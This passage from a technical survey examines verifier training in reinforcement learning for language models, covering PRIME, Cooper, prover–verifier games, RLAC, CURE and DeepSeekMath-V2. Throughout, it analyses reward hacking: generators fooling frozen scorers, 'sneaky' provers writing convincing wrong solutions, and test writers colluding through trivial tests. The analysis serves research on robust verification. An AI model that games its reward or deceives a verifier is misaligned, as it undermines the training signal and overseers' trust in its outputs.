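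For example, suppose the reference model writes a sound first step half the time. It then reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a sound step and 20% of the time after an unsound one. After training, the scoring model is 1.8 times as likely as the reference model to write each right answer and 0.2 times as likely to write each wrong one. With β set to 1 for readability, the rewards are:

| First step | Final answer | Reward for first step | Reward for the rest | Total score |
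|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | +0.39 | +0.20 | +0.59 |
| Sound | Wrong | +0.39 | −2.00 | −1.61 |
| Unsound | Right | −0.65 | +1.24 | +0.59 |
| Unsound | Wrong | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.61 |

The scoring model now writes the sound step 74% of the time instead of 50%, so the step's reward is log(0.74 / 0.50), or +0.39, even though it had no label marking it as sound.

The identity holds exactly for any scoring model, but it does not make the scores accurate. The labels constrain only the totals for answers that the generator wrote, while a running total depends on every way the partial answer could end. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises this mismatch between training on whole answers and scoring partial ones. *rePIRL* (2026) points out that PRIME assumes the final reward splits perfectly into rewards for each step.

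### Training with PRIME

The generator, the scoring model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is initially zero. In each training step, the generator writes four answers to each of 256 questions. PRIME grades mathematics answers against an answer key and code by running tests. It discards questions that are too easy or too hard, calculates the token rewards for the remaining answers, and then uses the same grades to update the scoring model.

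The generator's advantage has two parts, one from the grades and one from the token rewards. Both are calculated with RLOO, which compares an answer with the average of the other answers to the same question. For the second part, each token gets the sum of the adjusted rewards from its own position onwards, much as in Tango.

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for RLOO with the grades alone. Each step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward and so took about half the time. The gain was smaller with other algorithms. With GRPO, for example, the average rose from 36.1% to 37.8%.

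The token rewards also make reward hacking possible. Cui and colleagues compare them to potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But that guarantee normally holds only if every finished answer has the same potential. In PRIME, a finished answer's potential is its total score, so an answer that fools the scoring model still earns extra reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another method, PURE, was motivated by the related concern that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors, and that the generator can exploit steps that score too highly.

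PRIME protects against this in two ways. The grade still counts against a wrong answer, and the next update trains the scoring model to give that answer a lower score.

### Updated and frozen scoring models in PRIME

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues first trained a scoring model, EurusPRM, on 500,000 extra examples from Llama and Qwen models. They updated it throughout one run and froze it in another, then tracked its accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers. The frozen model was accurate at first but gradually got worse, while the updated model improved. The generator also scored higher on the benchmarks in the run with updates.

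Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence that updating reduces reward hacking. The control shows that a frozen scoring model can become outdated, but its accuracy could fall simply because the generator improved, without any hacking. The grades also remained part of the reward in every run, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the scoring model were the only source of reward.

A third run did better than both. Its scoring model started as a copy of the fine-tuned generator and learned only from the generator's answers during training. The 500,000 extra examples therefore seem to have hurt performance. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the examples came from other models, whose answers differ from the generator's.

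A larger scoring model did not help much either. A 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 32.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with a 3-billion-parameter scoring model, 32.6% with a 7-billion one and 31.8% with a 14-billion one. This weighs against the claim that the verifier limits progress, at least when an answer key is available and the proposed improvement is a larger scoring model.

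### One step of Cooper

Cooper is a more demanding test of a learned verifier because the scoring model alone sets the generator's reward. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) first trained this model, VerifyRM, on answers that a rule checker and a language model had graded the same way. VerifyRM has 1.5 billion parameters and scores the generator's answer between 0 and 1, given the question and the reference answer.

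Each training step then updates both models:

1. The generator writes 16 answers to a question. VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the generator using those scores.
2. Cooper randomly picks one of the answers that the rule checker accepts. An assistant model rewrites it into a wrong solution of similar length, and the rule checker confirms that it no longer accepts the result. Cooper then trains VerifyRM to score the original above the altered version.

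The second update is contrastive, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two scores, before VerifyRM converts them to the 0-to-1 scale:

```
loss = −log σ( score of correct answer − score of altered answer )
```

The loss is 0.31 if VerifyRM scores the correct answer 1 point above the altered one, and 2.13 if it scores the altered answer 2 points higher. In the second case, the update pushes about three times as hard in favor of the correct answer, so training concentrates on pairs that VerifyRM ranks wrongly.

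Cooper relies on the rule checker's acceptances but not its rejections. Hong and colleagues tested the checker, Math-Verify, on 1,098 mathematics answers, half of them right. It accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were right, and rejected 738, of which 204 (28%) were right. Rejections are less reliable because a right answer can easily be in a format that the rules do not recognise, whereas a wrong answer rarely matches the key by accident.

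Rules can reject right answers with unusual formatting, a weakness that VerifyRM is supposed to fix. If Cooper used answers rejected by the rules as its wrong examples, it could teach VerifyRM to make the same mistake. Cooper avoids most of this problem by altering a correct answer to make it wrong. But it still relies on the rules to confirm that the altered answer is wrong, so if the rewrite changes only the format, a right answer could be used as a wrong example.

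### Cooper's frozen-scorer control

Hong and colleagues trained two small generators with three kinds of reward: rules alone, a frozen VerifyRM and Cooper. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The averages were recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages for Qwen do not match them. The larger discrepancy is in the run with the frozen VerifyRM, for which the paper gives 38.9%.

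| Generator | Before training (%) | Rules (%) | Frozen VerifyRM (%) | Cooper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

With the frozen scorer, the training reward in the Qwen run jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. It was 29.7% in the final results. In the Cooper run, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than PRIME's control provides, and accuracy under the frozen scorer collapsed with both generators.

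Cooper outperformed the frozen scorer by 28.9 points for Qwen and 17.9 for Llama, but it outperformed simple rules by only 0.54 and 0.50 points. Hong and colleagues report one result per configuration, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. In these experiments, a developer could have avoided the frozen scorer's failure either by updating the scoring model or by using the rules.

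VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy did not predict the collapse. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 89.4% on the mathematics part of VerifyBench, a test of verifiers that compare answers with a reference. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which resisted hacking in Huang and colleagues' experiment with a different generator, scored 82.2%.

VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark stayed near 89.7% during Cooper's training, so the updates did not noticeably reduce it. Whatever prevented the collapse did not show up in its benchmark accuracy either.

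### Fresh verdicts, negative examples and long reasoning

PRIME and Cooper use new answers from the generator, but neither separates the effect of fresh data from the effects of the other parts of verifier training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three of those parts in *Aletheia*, their January 2026 study of code verifiers. Each verifier saw two to five programs and had to pick the only fully correct one. The labels came from running the programs against tests.

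The full method used GRPO with long written reasoning. The researchers compared it with versions that each lacked one component, using models of three sizes:

| Component removed | Accuracy lost, 1.5B verifier (points) | Accuracy lost, 14B verifier (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh verdicts | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Negative examples | 12.1 | about 12.6 |
| Long reasoning | 9.0 | 26.3 |

"Fresh" here refers to verdicts that the verifier wrote during its own training. In the study, small verifiers benefited most from learning from their own latest verdicts, and large ones from long reasoning. The programs came from a fixed set, so the study does not test whether a verifier needs new answers from a changing generator, which is an assumption behind PRIME and Cooper.

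Even for small verifiers, part of the benefit of fresh verdicts may be better formatting. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained without them gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. Its overall accuracy was about 21%, so roughly half of its readable verdicts were right. The fully trained verifier of the same size was right 44% of the time overall. Much of the 23-point gap could therefore come from unreadable verdicts, although the readable ones may have been on easier problems.

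Negative examples helped at every size. At larger sizes, training without them became unstable, and the reward levelled off or fell. This supports PRIME's and Cooper's use of wrong answers, although their scoring models learn differently from these text-writing verifiers.

### Do altered answers resemble real exploits?

Hong and colleagues designed Cooper's prompt to produce wrong answers that resemble real model errors, with faulty reasoning, an incorrect result and plausible-sounding information. Such answers look nothing like the single characters and gibberish that fooled the verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Hong and colleagues do not show what fooled the frozen VerifyRM or test whether the altered answers resemble it.

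The *Aletheia* results suggest that training on one kind of error transfers only partly to another. Every wrong program in the training set failed at least half of its tests. The best 14-billion-parameter verifier was 88.0% accurate on new problems with similar programs, but only 66.8% accurate when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Misleading edits designed to exploit known biases in language-model judges lowered its accuracy less, to 83.7%. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the same size as VerifyRM, fell from 49.6% to about 41% in both cases.

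Cooper may still work without realistic examples. The correct and altered answers in a pair have similar style and length, so the most reliable way to tell them apart is to compare the result with the reference answer. A scoring model that learns to do this should also reject gibberish. Frequent updates might also help simply by changing the scoring model before the generator can fully learn any one trick.

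If the rule checker accepts none of the 16 answers to a question, Cooper has no correct answer to alter, so it skips that question when it updates VerifyRM. The generator still learns from VerifyRM's scores on that question, so a trick that fools VerifyRM could spread on the hardest questions without direct correction. Cooper would then have to rely on what VerifyRM learns from easier questions.

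PRIME handles this differently by training its scoring model on the generator's actual wrong answers. If the generator discovers a trick, the next update includes examples of it labelled "wrong", provided the question passes the difficulty filter. But PRIME treats every answer the key rejects as wrong, so its scoring model can learn to penalise right answers in unusual formats. A combination might work better, in which Cooper keeps its altered answers and adds real ones that both the rules and a stronger model reject.

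## Prover–verifier games, RLAC and CURE: training one model to expose another's errors

PRIME and Cooper train their scoring models on wrong answers, but neither searches for outputs that the verifier would wrongly accept. In prover–verifier games, researchers train a model to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, then use those solutions to train a better verifier. RLAC trains a critic to name the requirement that an output most likely fails, and CURE trains a model to write tests that separate right programs from wrong ones. These methods change which errors turn up during training, but they still need a separate way to confirm that each one is an error.

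### A generator that tries to fool the verifier

Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse proposed prover–verifier games in 2021 and tried them in toy settings. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to models from the GPT-4 family solving school-level word problems. They mainly wanted to make solutions easy for people to check, but their method is also an early example of training the prover and verifier together to reduce the verifier's false positives.

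One generator plays two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. In the helpful role, it should write right solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier is a scoring model, and in the main run it had a thousandth of the generator's size, measured by training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. A new verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the initial generator and the generators of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong, and an answer key supplies the labels.
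2. A new generator trains against that verifier with PPO, with a randomly chosen role for each problem.

Both models restart from their initial weights every round, so only the verifier's mix of examples changes.

The generator's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch:

```
reward = +V′   if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role
         −V′   if V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role
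         −1    if V′ ≤ 0
```

Suppose a batch contains four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The table shows what each would earn in either role.

| Solution | Verifier score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

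The sneaky role earns nothing for an obvious mistake, because a wrong solution that scores below average gets −1.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward rule, which gives the prover the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role and −2 if it does not. This worked less well. The sneaky role quickly learned to write wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. The researchers suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role without checking the mathematics. Under the stricter rule, a small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the original rule, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

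### Accuracy, human checking and resistance to attack

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a generator only to reach the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these more slowly and less accurately than the initial model's solutions.

Over the rounds of the game, the helpful role solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's. It solved substantially more problems than the initial model but fewer than the baseline, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. They recruited 75 people and collected 15,983 judgements for this comparison.

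People also became worse at judging the sneaky role's solutions, whose flaws became subtler. The evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their answers. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

The test most relevant to reward hacking measured how hard the verifiers were to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new generators solely to attack the verifiers from each round. Later verifiers generally withstood more steps of the attackers' training. When the verifier was a hundredth of the generator's size, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, some attacks succeeded until round four. This is better evidence of robustness than *RL Tango* offers, although stronger or different attacks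 might have worked.

The researchers also tested a simpler procedure without roles. They trained the generator only on the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. The generator generally took longer to fall below 20% in later rounds, so retraining the verifier after the generator has hacked it can help even without a sneaky role. However, they found no clear evidence that this made solutions easier for people to judge.

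In the main game, a verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust over the rounds, and a verifier one ten-thousandth the generator's size made training unstable. Poorly chosen settings may have caused these problems. The researchers also suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, a larger verifier may not always improve this kind of training.

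The models and problems are now dated, and even in 2024 the researchers called the dataset relatively easy. Every problem also had a known answer, which the game requires to label solutions for the verifier and to decide whether a solution fits its role.

### RLAC: a critic names the fault and a validator checks it

Many tasks have no single answer to check. A biography can contain dozens of factual claims, and a program has to handle endless possible inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to choose what to check.

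Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output *a* for task *s* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so the ideal reward is the minimum of R over all of them. Since checking them all can be expensive or impossible, RLAC lets a critic pick one after reading the output:

```
generator:  maximise the average of R(s, a, c)
critic:     minimise the average of R(s, a, c)
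```

An external validator decides whether the output meets the requirement, so the critic cannot earn a reward by reporting an error that does not exist. In this report's terms, the critic and validator together form the verifier, of which only the critic is trained.

This game gives the same reward as checking everything if the critic finds a real fault whenever there is one. A weaker critic produces false positives, meaning that some faulty outputs are rewarded as correct. Suppose 30% of outputs are fully correct and the critic finds a real fault in only 60% of the others. The average reward is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, although the true reward is 0.30. Training the critic should reduce this gap.

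In practice, RLAC updates both models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs. For the generator, the preferred output *a*⁺ passed the check and the other output *a*⁻ failed:

```
generator loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(a⁺)/P_ref(a⁺)) − log(P(a⁻)/P_ref(a⁻)) ] )
critic loss    = −log σ( β × [ log(Q(c⁺)/Q_ref(c⁺)) − log(Q(c⁻)/Q_ref(c⁻)) ] )
```

P and Q are the probabilities that the generator and critic assign to their outputs, and the reference versions are earlier copies of the same models. For the critic, *c*⁺ is a requirement that the generator's output failed, and the rejected *c*⁻ is either a requirement that the output met or an invalid one.

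### RLAC's results on biographies

Wu and colleagues trained models to write short biographies, using 120 people as subjects for training and 50 for testing. The critic flags a claim as false. The validator first confirms that the claim appears in the biography, so the critic cannot gain by inventing one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B. FactScore is the share of claims that are correct. FactTune-FS checks every claim, and ArmoRM is a fixed scoring model.

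| Method | Correct claims | Wrong claims | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC made 5.7 times fewer validator calls than FactTune-FS and had a slightly higher FactScore, though its biographies also contained slightly fewer correct claims.

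RLAC needs fewer validator calls because it checks four claims per biography instead of all of them. With 120 people, ten biographies each and four claims per biography, a round needs 4,800 checks, so the 76,800 calls correspond to 16 rounds. A finished FactTune-FS biography contained about 29 claims. RLAC also checked four claims in each of the shorter, four-sentence biographies, where the reduction in calls was smaller, at 4.4 times. These figures leave out the computation used by the critic, which is as large as the generator and writes four accusations per biography, so the reduction in total computation is probably smaller unless each validator call is very computationally intensive.

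*RLAC* (2025) includes two controls with the smaller Qwen3-4B. In one, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and FactScore fell to 0.607, just below the untrained model's 0.619, which suggests that a trained critic helps only when the labels are reliable.

The other is a frozen-critic control, equivalent here to freezing the verifier. With the critic frozen, the generator reached a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached when the critic also learned. The researchers call the frozen result superficial because the generator got there by writing less. Its biographies had 17.8 correct claims on average, fewer than before training, compared with 21.6 when both models learned. The objection is reasonable, but the longer biographies also contained more wrong claims, 4.8 compared with 3.8. Which result is better depends on how much a missing fact matters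 compared with a false one.

### RLAC's results on code

For programming tasks, the critic writes a test input meant to break the generator's program. The validator runs both that program and a reference program on the input and compares the outputs. AceCoder-Rule, the main comparison, runs the dataset's existing tests instead. The scores below are averages over nine benchmark results.

| Generator | Before training (%) | Fixed scoring model (%) | AceCoder-Rule (%) | RLAC (%) |
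|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC has the best averages, but it beats AceCoder-Rule by only 0.9 and 0.7 points, which could easily be within the variation between runs. Its more impressive claim is that it executed roughly 97.5% fewer tests, 192,000 compared with about 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule. However, RLAC also trained on only 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per training problem, RLAC ran about 96 tests and AceCoder-Rule about 357, so the critic's choice of tests accounts for a nearly 4-fold reduction, and using fewer problems accounts for the rest of the 41-fold total. AceCoder-Rule might have done nearly as well with 2,000 problems too.

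The comparison with a frozen critic favours RLAC more on code than on biographies. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the learning critic. A better generator leaves fewer errors to find, which could explain part of the fall. But the generator trained with the learning critic ended up better, scoring 93.3% on HumanEval compared with 92.1%, so the generator's improvement alone probably does not explain the gap between the critics. The difference in scores is tiny, though, at two of the benchmark's 164 problems. The preprint also reports that the frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones.

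RLAC's labels on code are also less independent than they seem. The dataset has no reference programs, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the dataset's tests, which GPT-4o had written. They report 99.7% accuracy for the kept programs. But the critic searches for unusual inputs, where the reference programs may be much less reliable. If the reference program is wrong on such an input and the generator's program is right, the critic still earns its reward and the generator loses. Training can therefore teach the critic to find the reference programs' mistakes as well as the generator's.

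### How CURE rewards a test

CURE trains a single model to write both programs and unit tests. Unlike RLAC's critic, the model must supply each test's expected output as well as its input, so a test can itself be wrong. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive a reward from how well a test separates a right program from a wrong one.

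They define three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

They also assume that a right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Now run one right and one wrong program on the same test. The right program does better if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). The wrong program does better if the test is incorrect and it passes anyway, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise they tie. The right program's average lead per test is therefore

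```
μ = p_u × (1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u) × p_00
```

For example, if 60% of tests are correct and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones, μ is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. When μ is positive, the right program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one if there are enough tests. Wang and colleagues prove that with *m* independent tests, the probability that it does so is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). This bound is very loose, since with 16 tests and the numbers above it guarantees only about 18%, while the exact probability under the same assumptions is about 98%.

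To reward individual tests, CURE estimates μ for each one from the programs the model has just written. If every right program passes the test, CURE treats the test as correct and sets p_u to 1, so μ is the share of wrong programs that fail. If any right program fails, CURE sets p_u to 0, and μ is minus the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying by the number of wrong programs gives the reward:

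```
reward = +(wrong programs that fail the test)   if every right program passes
         −(wrong programs that pass the test)   if any right program fails
```

With two right programs and three wrong ones, four possible tests would earn the following.

| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and demanding | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| Correct but too easy | 2 | 3 | 0 |
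| Incorrect, and one wrong program agrees with it | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, and no program agrees with it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler reward that gives 1 whenever all the correct programs pass would treat the first two tests as equally good. Wang and colleagues tried it and found that wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the derived reward.

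### Where CURE's labels come from

Wang and colleagues emphasise that CURE needs no reference programs, but it does need existing unit tests, because it counts a program as correct only if the program passes all of them. The coder's reward is the number of these tests that its program passes, and the generated tests do not affect it.

This limits what the test writer can learn. Suppose a generated test exposes a bug in a program that passes all the existing tests. CURE treats the program as correct, so it counts the test as wrong and gives it a reward of zero or less. The test writer is therefore not rewarded for finding errors that the existing tests miss, which are the errors that matter most for reward hacking.

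When the coder never solves a problem, there are no correct programs to compare against, so the reward favours the tests that the most programs fail. Tests with wrong expected outputs easily meet this criterion. Unless training skips such problems, the test writer could learn to write incorrect tests.

### CURE's gains

The researchers trained on 4,500 programming problems and tested on five benchmarks. The table gives averages over those benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. "Best of 16" means the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and submits the program that passes the most tests.

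| Model | Correct tests (%) | Correct programs, one attempt (%) | Best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| After CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| After CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (writes long reasoning) | 52.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 |
| After CURE | 78.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

Across the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the average gains were 37.8 points in test accuracy, 5.3 in the accuracy of single programs and 9.0 when selecting the best of 16 programs. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three at coding, test accuracy rose by 26 points, but both programming measures rose by less than two. Better tests help most when a model writes some correct programs but cannot identify them.

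The 5.3-point gain is not clear evidence for co-evolving training either, because rewarding programs with existing tests is ordinary reinforcement learning. However, Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which only the coder learned, and they report that it did worse than CURE, particularly when the model had to choose among its own programs, where better tests should help.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with tests written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward, keeping the test writer fixed. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from the dataset's own tests. This is encouraging for tasks with no existing tests, but a longer run would give the 14B model more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the generated tests.

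### Why opposed training may never settle

RLAC's theory assumes that training reaches a balance at which neither model can do better by changing alone, but gradient updates do not always reach it. In the standard counterexample, one player changes a number x to reduce the payoff xy, while the other changes a number y to increase it.

Suppose a generator writes biographies with two kinds of error, wrong dates and wrong names. Let x be positive when it makes more date errors and y be positive when the critic checks dates more than names, with negative values for the reverse. The critic does well when x and y have the same sign, so the generator shifts towards the kind of error the critic checks less, and the critic then shifts its checks to match. The two are in balance only at x = y = 0, where both errors are equally common and the critic checks for both equally.

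If both players take a gradient step of size *h* at the same time, then

```
new x = x − h·y
new y = y + h·x

(new x)² + (new y)² = (x² − 2hxy + h²y²) + (y² + 2hxy + h²x²)
                    = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)
```

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the balance point by √(1 + h²), which is greater than 1. With *h* = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step. After 100 steps it is 1.6 times as large, and after 1,000 steps it is 145 times as large. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this happens at any learning rate. Smaller steps only slow the growth. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same total movement as a thousand of size 0.1, but they make the distance only 1.65 times as large.

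The example applies most directly to RLAC, where the generator and critic push the same quantity in opposite directions. RLAC's published algorithm also collects both models' data before updating either, so its updates are effectively simultaneous. The example applies partly to prover–verifier games, where the sneaky role opposes the verifier but the helpful role does not. It does not apply to CURE, because a better test does not lower the coder's reward. Language models are much more complicated than two numbers, so the example shows only that cycling is possible. The published RLAC runs improved after a small initial dip and showed no obvious cycles.

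One of several remedies is to update the players in turn, so that each responds to the other's latest move. In the xy game with small steps, this stops the players from moving ever further from the balance point, although they still circle it. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) found that taking turns generally makes convergence easier in games of this type.

The extragradient method goes further. Each player takes a trial step, sees where that would leave both of them, and then makes the real move from the original position using the gradient at the trial point. In the xy game this gives

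```
new x = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy
new y = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx
```

and multiplies the distance by √(1 − h² + h⁴), which is less than 1 when *h* is below 1. With *h* = 0.1, the distance now shrinks by 0.5% per step. Optimistic updates avoid the cost of a trial step by using the previous gradient to predict the next one, and *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that they also converge in games like this. But *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) points out that the usual guarantee for extragradient assumes exact gradients. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradients from a limited number of samples, so the paper's remedy for noisy problems, a trial step larger than the real one, is closer to what language models would need.

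A KL penalty can also help. If a penalty pulls both players in the xy game towards zero with strength 0.1, steps of size 0.1 shrink their distance from zero at the same rate as extragradient. But in real training, the penalty pulls each model towards its reference copy, which is unlikely to be the balance point, so the models may settle somewhere worse.

Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier on solutions from every earlier round as well as the latest, which is perhaps the most practical remedy for language models. A verifier trained only on the latest sneaky solutions can lose the ability to reject older ones, which makes it easier for the generator to return to them.

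### Adversarial test writers in 2026

Newer work has concentrated on code, where running a program gives quick feedback. *Code-A1* (2026) uses more directly opposed rewards than CURE. It rewards one model for passing tests and a separate model for writing tests that expose defects. The paper argues that a single model in both roles could collude with itself by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass. CURE avoids this because generated tests do not affect the coder's reward, but this also means that a strong test writer cannot directly push the coder to improve.

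Code-A1 uses separate models to write code and tests, so the test writer can be shown the program it is trained to break, as RLAC's critic is. The reward for tests balances difficulty with validity, because if only difficulty counted, the easiest way to make a program fail would be to write a wrong expected output. Code-A1 also replays past mistakes, which may reduce cycling. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder models, its coders matched or exceeded coders trained on human-annotated tests.

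*RM -RF* (2026) describes a similar system called UTRL, in which a test writer and a coder train against each other. UTRL's 3-billion-parameter test writer reportedly outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cooperative approach and trains one agent to alternate between writing code and testing it. The agent trained with only three such turns per problem, but in evaluation it kept improving its programs for more than 20 turns. Hacker–fixer loops also search for exploits, but they repair the verifier's code instead of training a model.

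*ACE* (2026) removes expected outputs from the tests. One model alternates between writing programs and writing test inputs, and the training signal comes from how the candidate programs behave on those inputs. This avoids CURE's problem of tests with wrong expected outputs. But when two programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which. If every candidate makes the same mistake, comparing them doesn't reveal it.

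## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs that have no final answer to match

A computer can test a program by running it, but a proof written in ordinary language needs a reader who can judge it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to be that reader and used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs. Human experts supplied the first labels, but in later rounds the system labelled new proofs itself by checking each one many times.

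### Why an answer key is not enough

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a nonsensical method. A grader that checks only the final answer would reward it. Many theorems also have no final answer to check. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same conclusion, whether or not the argument is valid.

Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. When checking proofs, these models also often accept ones with obvious logical flaws. Tango's method of training a verifier does not help here because its labels come from an answer key.

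### Training the verifier on expert grades

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0. The paper does not report how many proofs the experts graded.

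The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score. GRPO then trains it with this reward, which drops to zero if the output has the wrong format:

```
score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|
```

This reward has the same weakness as Tango's. A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that do not exist.

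### A second check on the verifier's analysis

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues also had experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it reports is invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the reported faults are real, its wording is accurate and its score fits them. The verifier's new reward is the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

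The table shows what four analyses of a fatally flawed proof would earn if the second check made no mistakes.

| Analysis | Score given | Score reward | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the real flaw and invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row reflects an explicit rule that the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore penalises invented faults, but only the score reward penalises missed ones.

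These rules could make the verifier more lenient. A verifier that cannot find a real flaw gets no reward for inventing one, but approving the proof gives it a reward of 1 if the proof is correct and 0.5 if the proof's faults are minor.

With the second check, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores stayed equally accurate. These quality grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades were also part of the training reward, so the rise is a gain in proxy reward. Human grades of the same analyses would have been much better evidence of improvement. The paper gives no figure for the accuracy of the verifier's scores, and no separate rates for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs.

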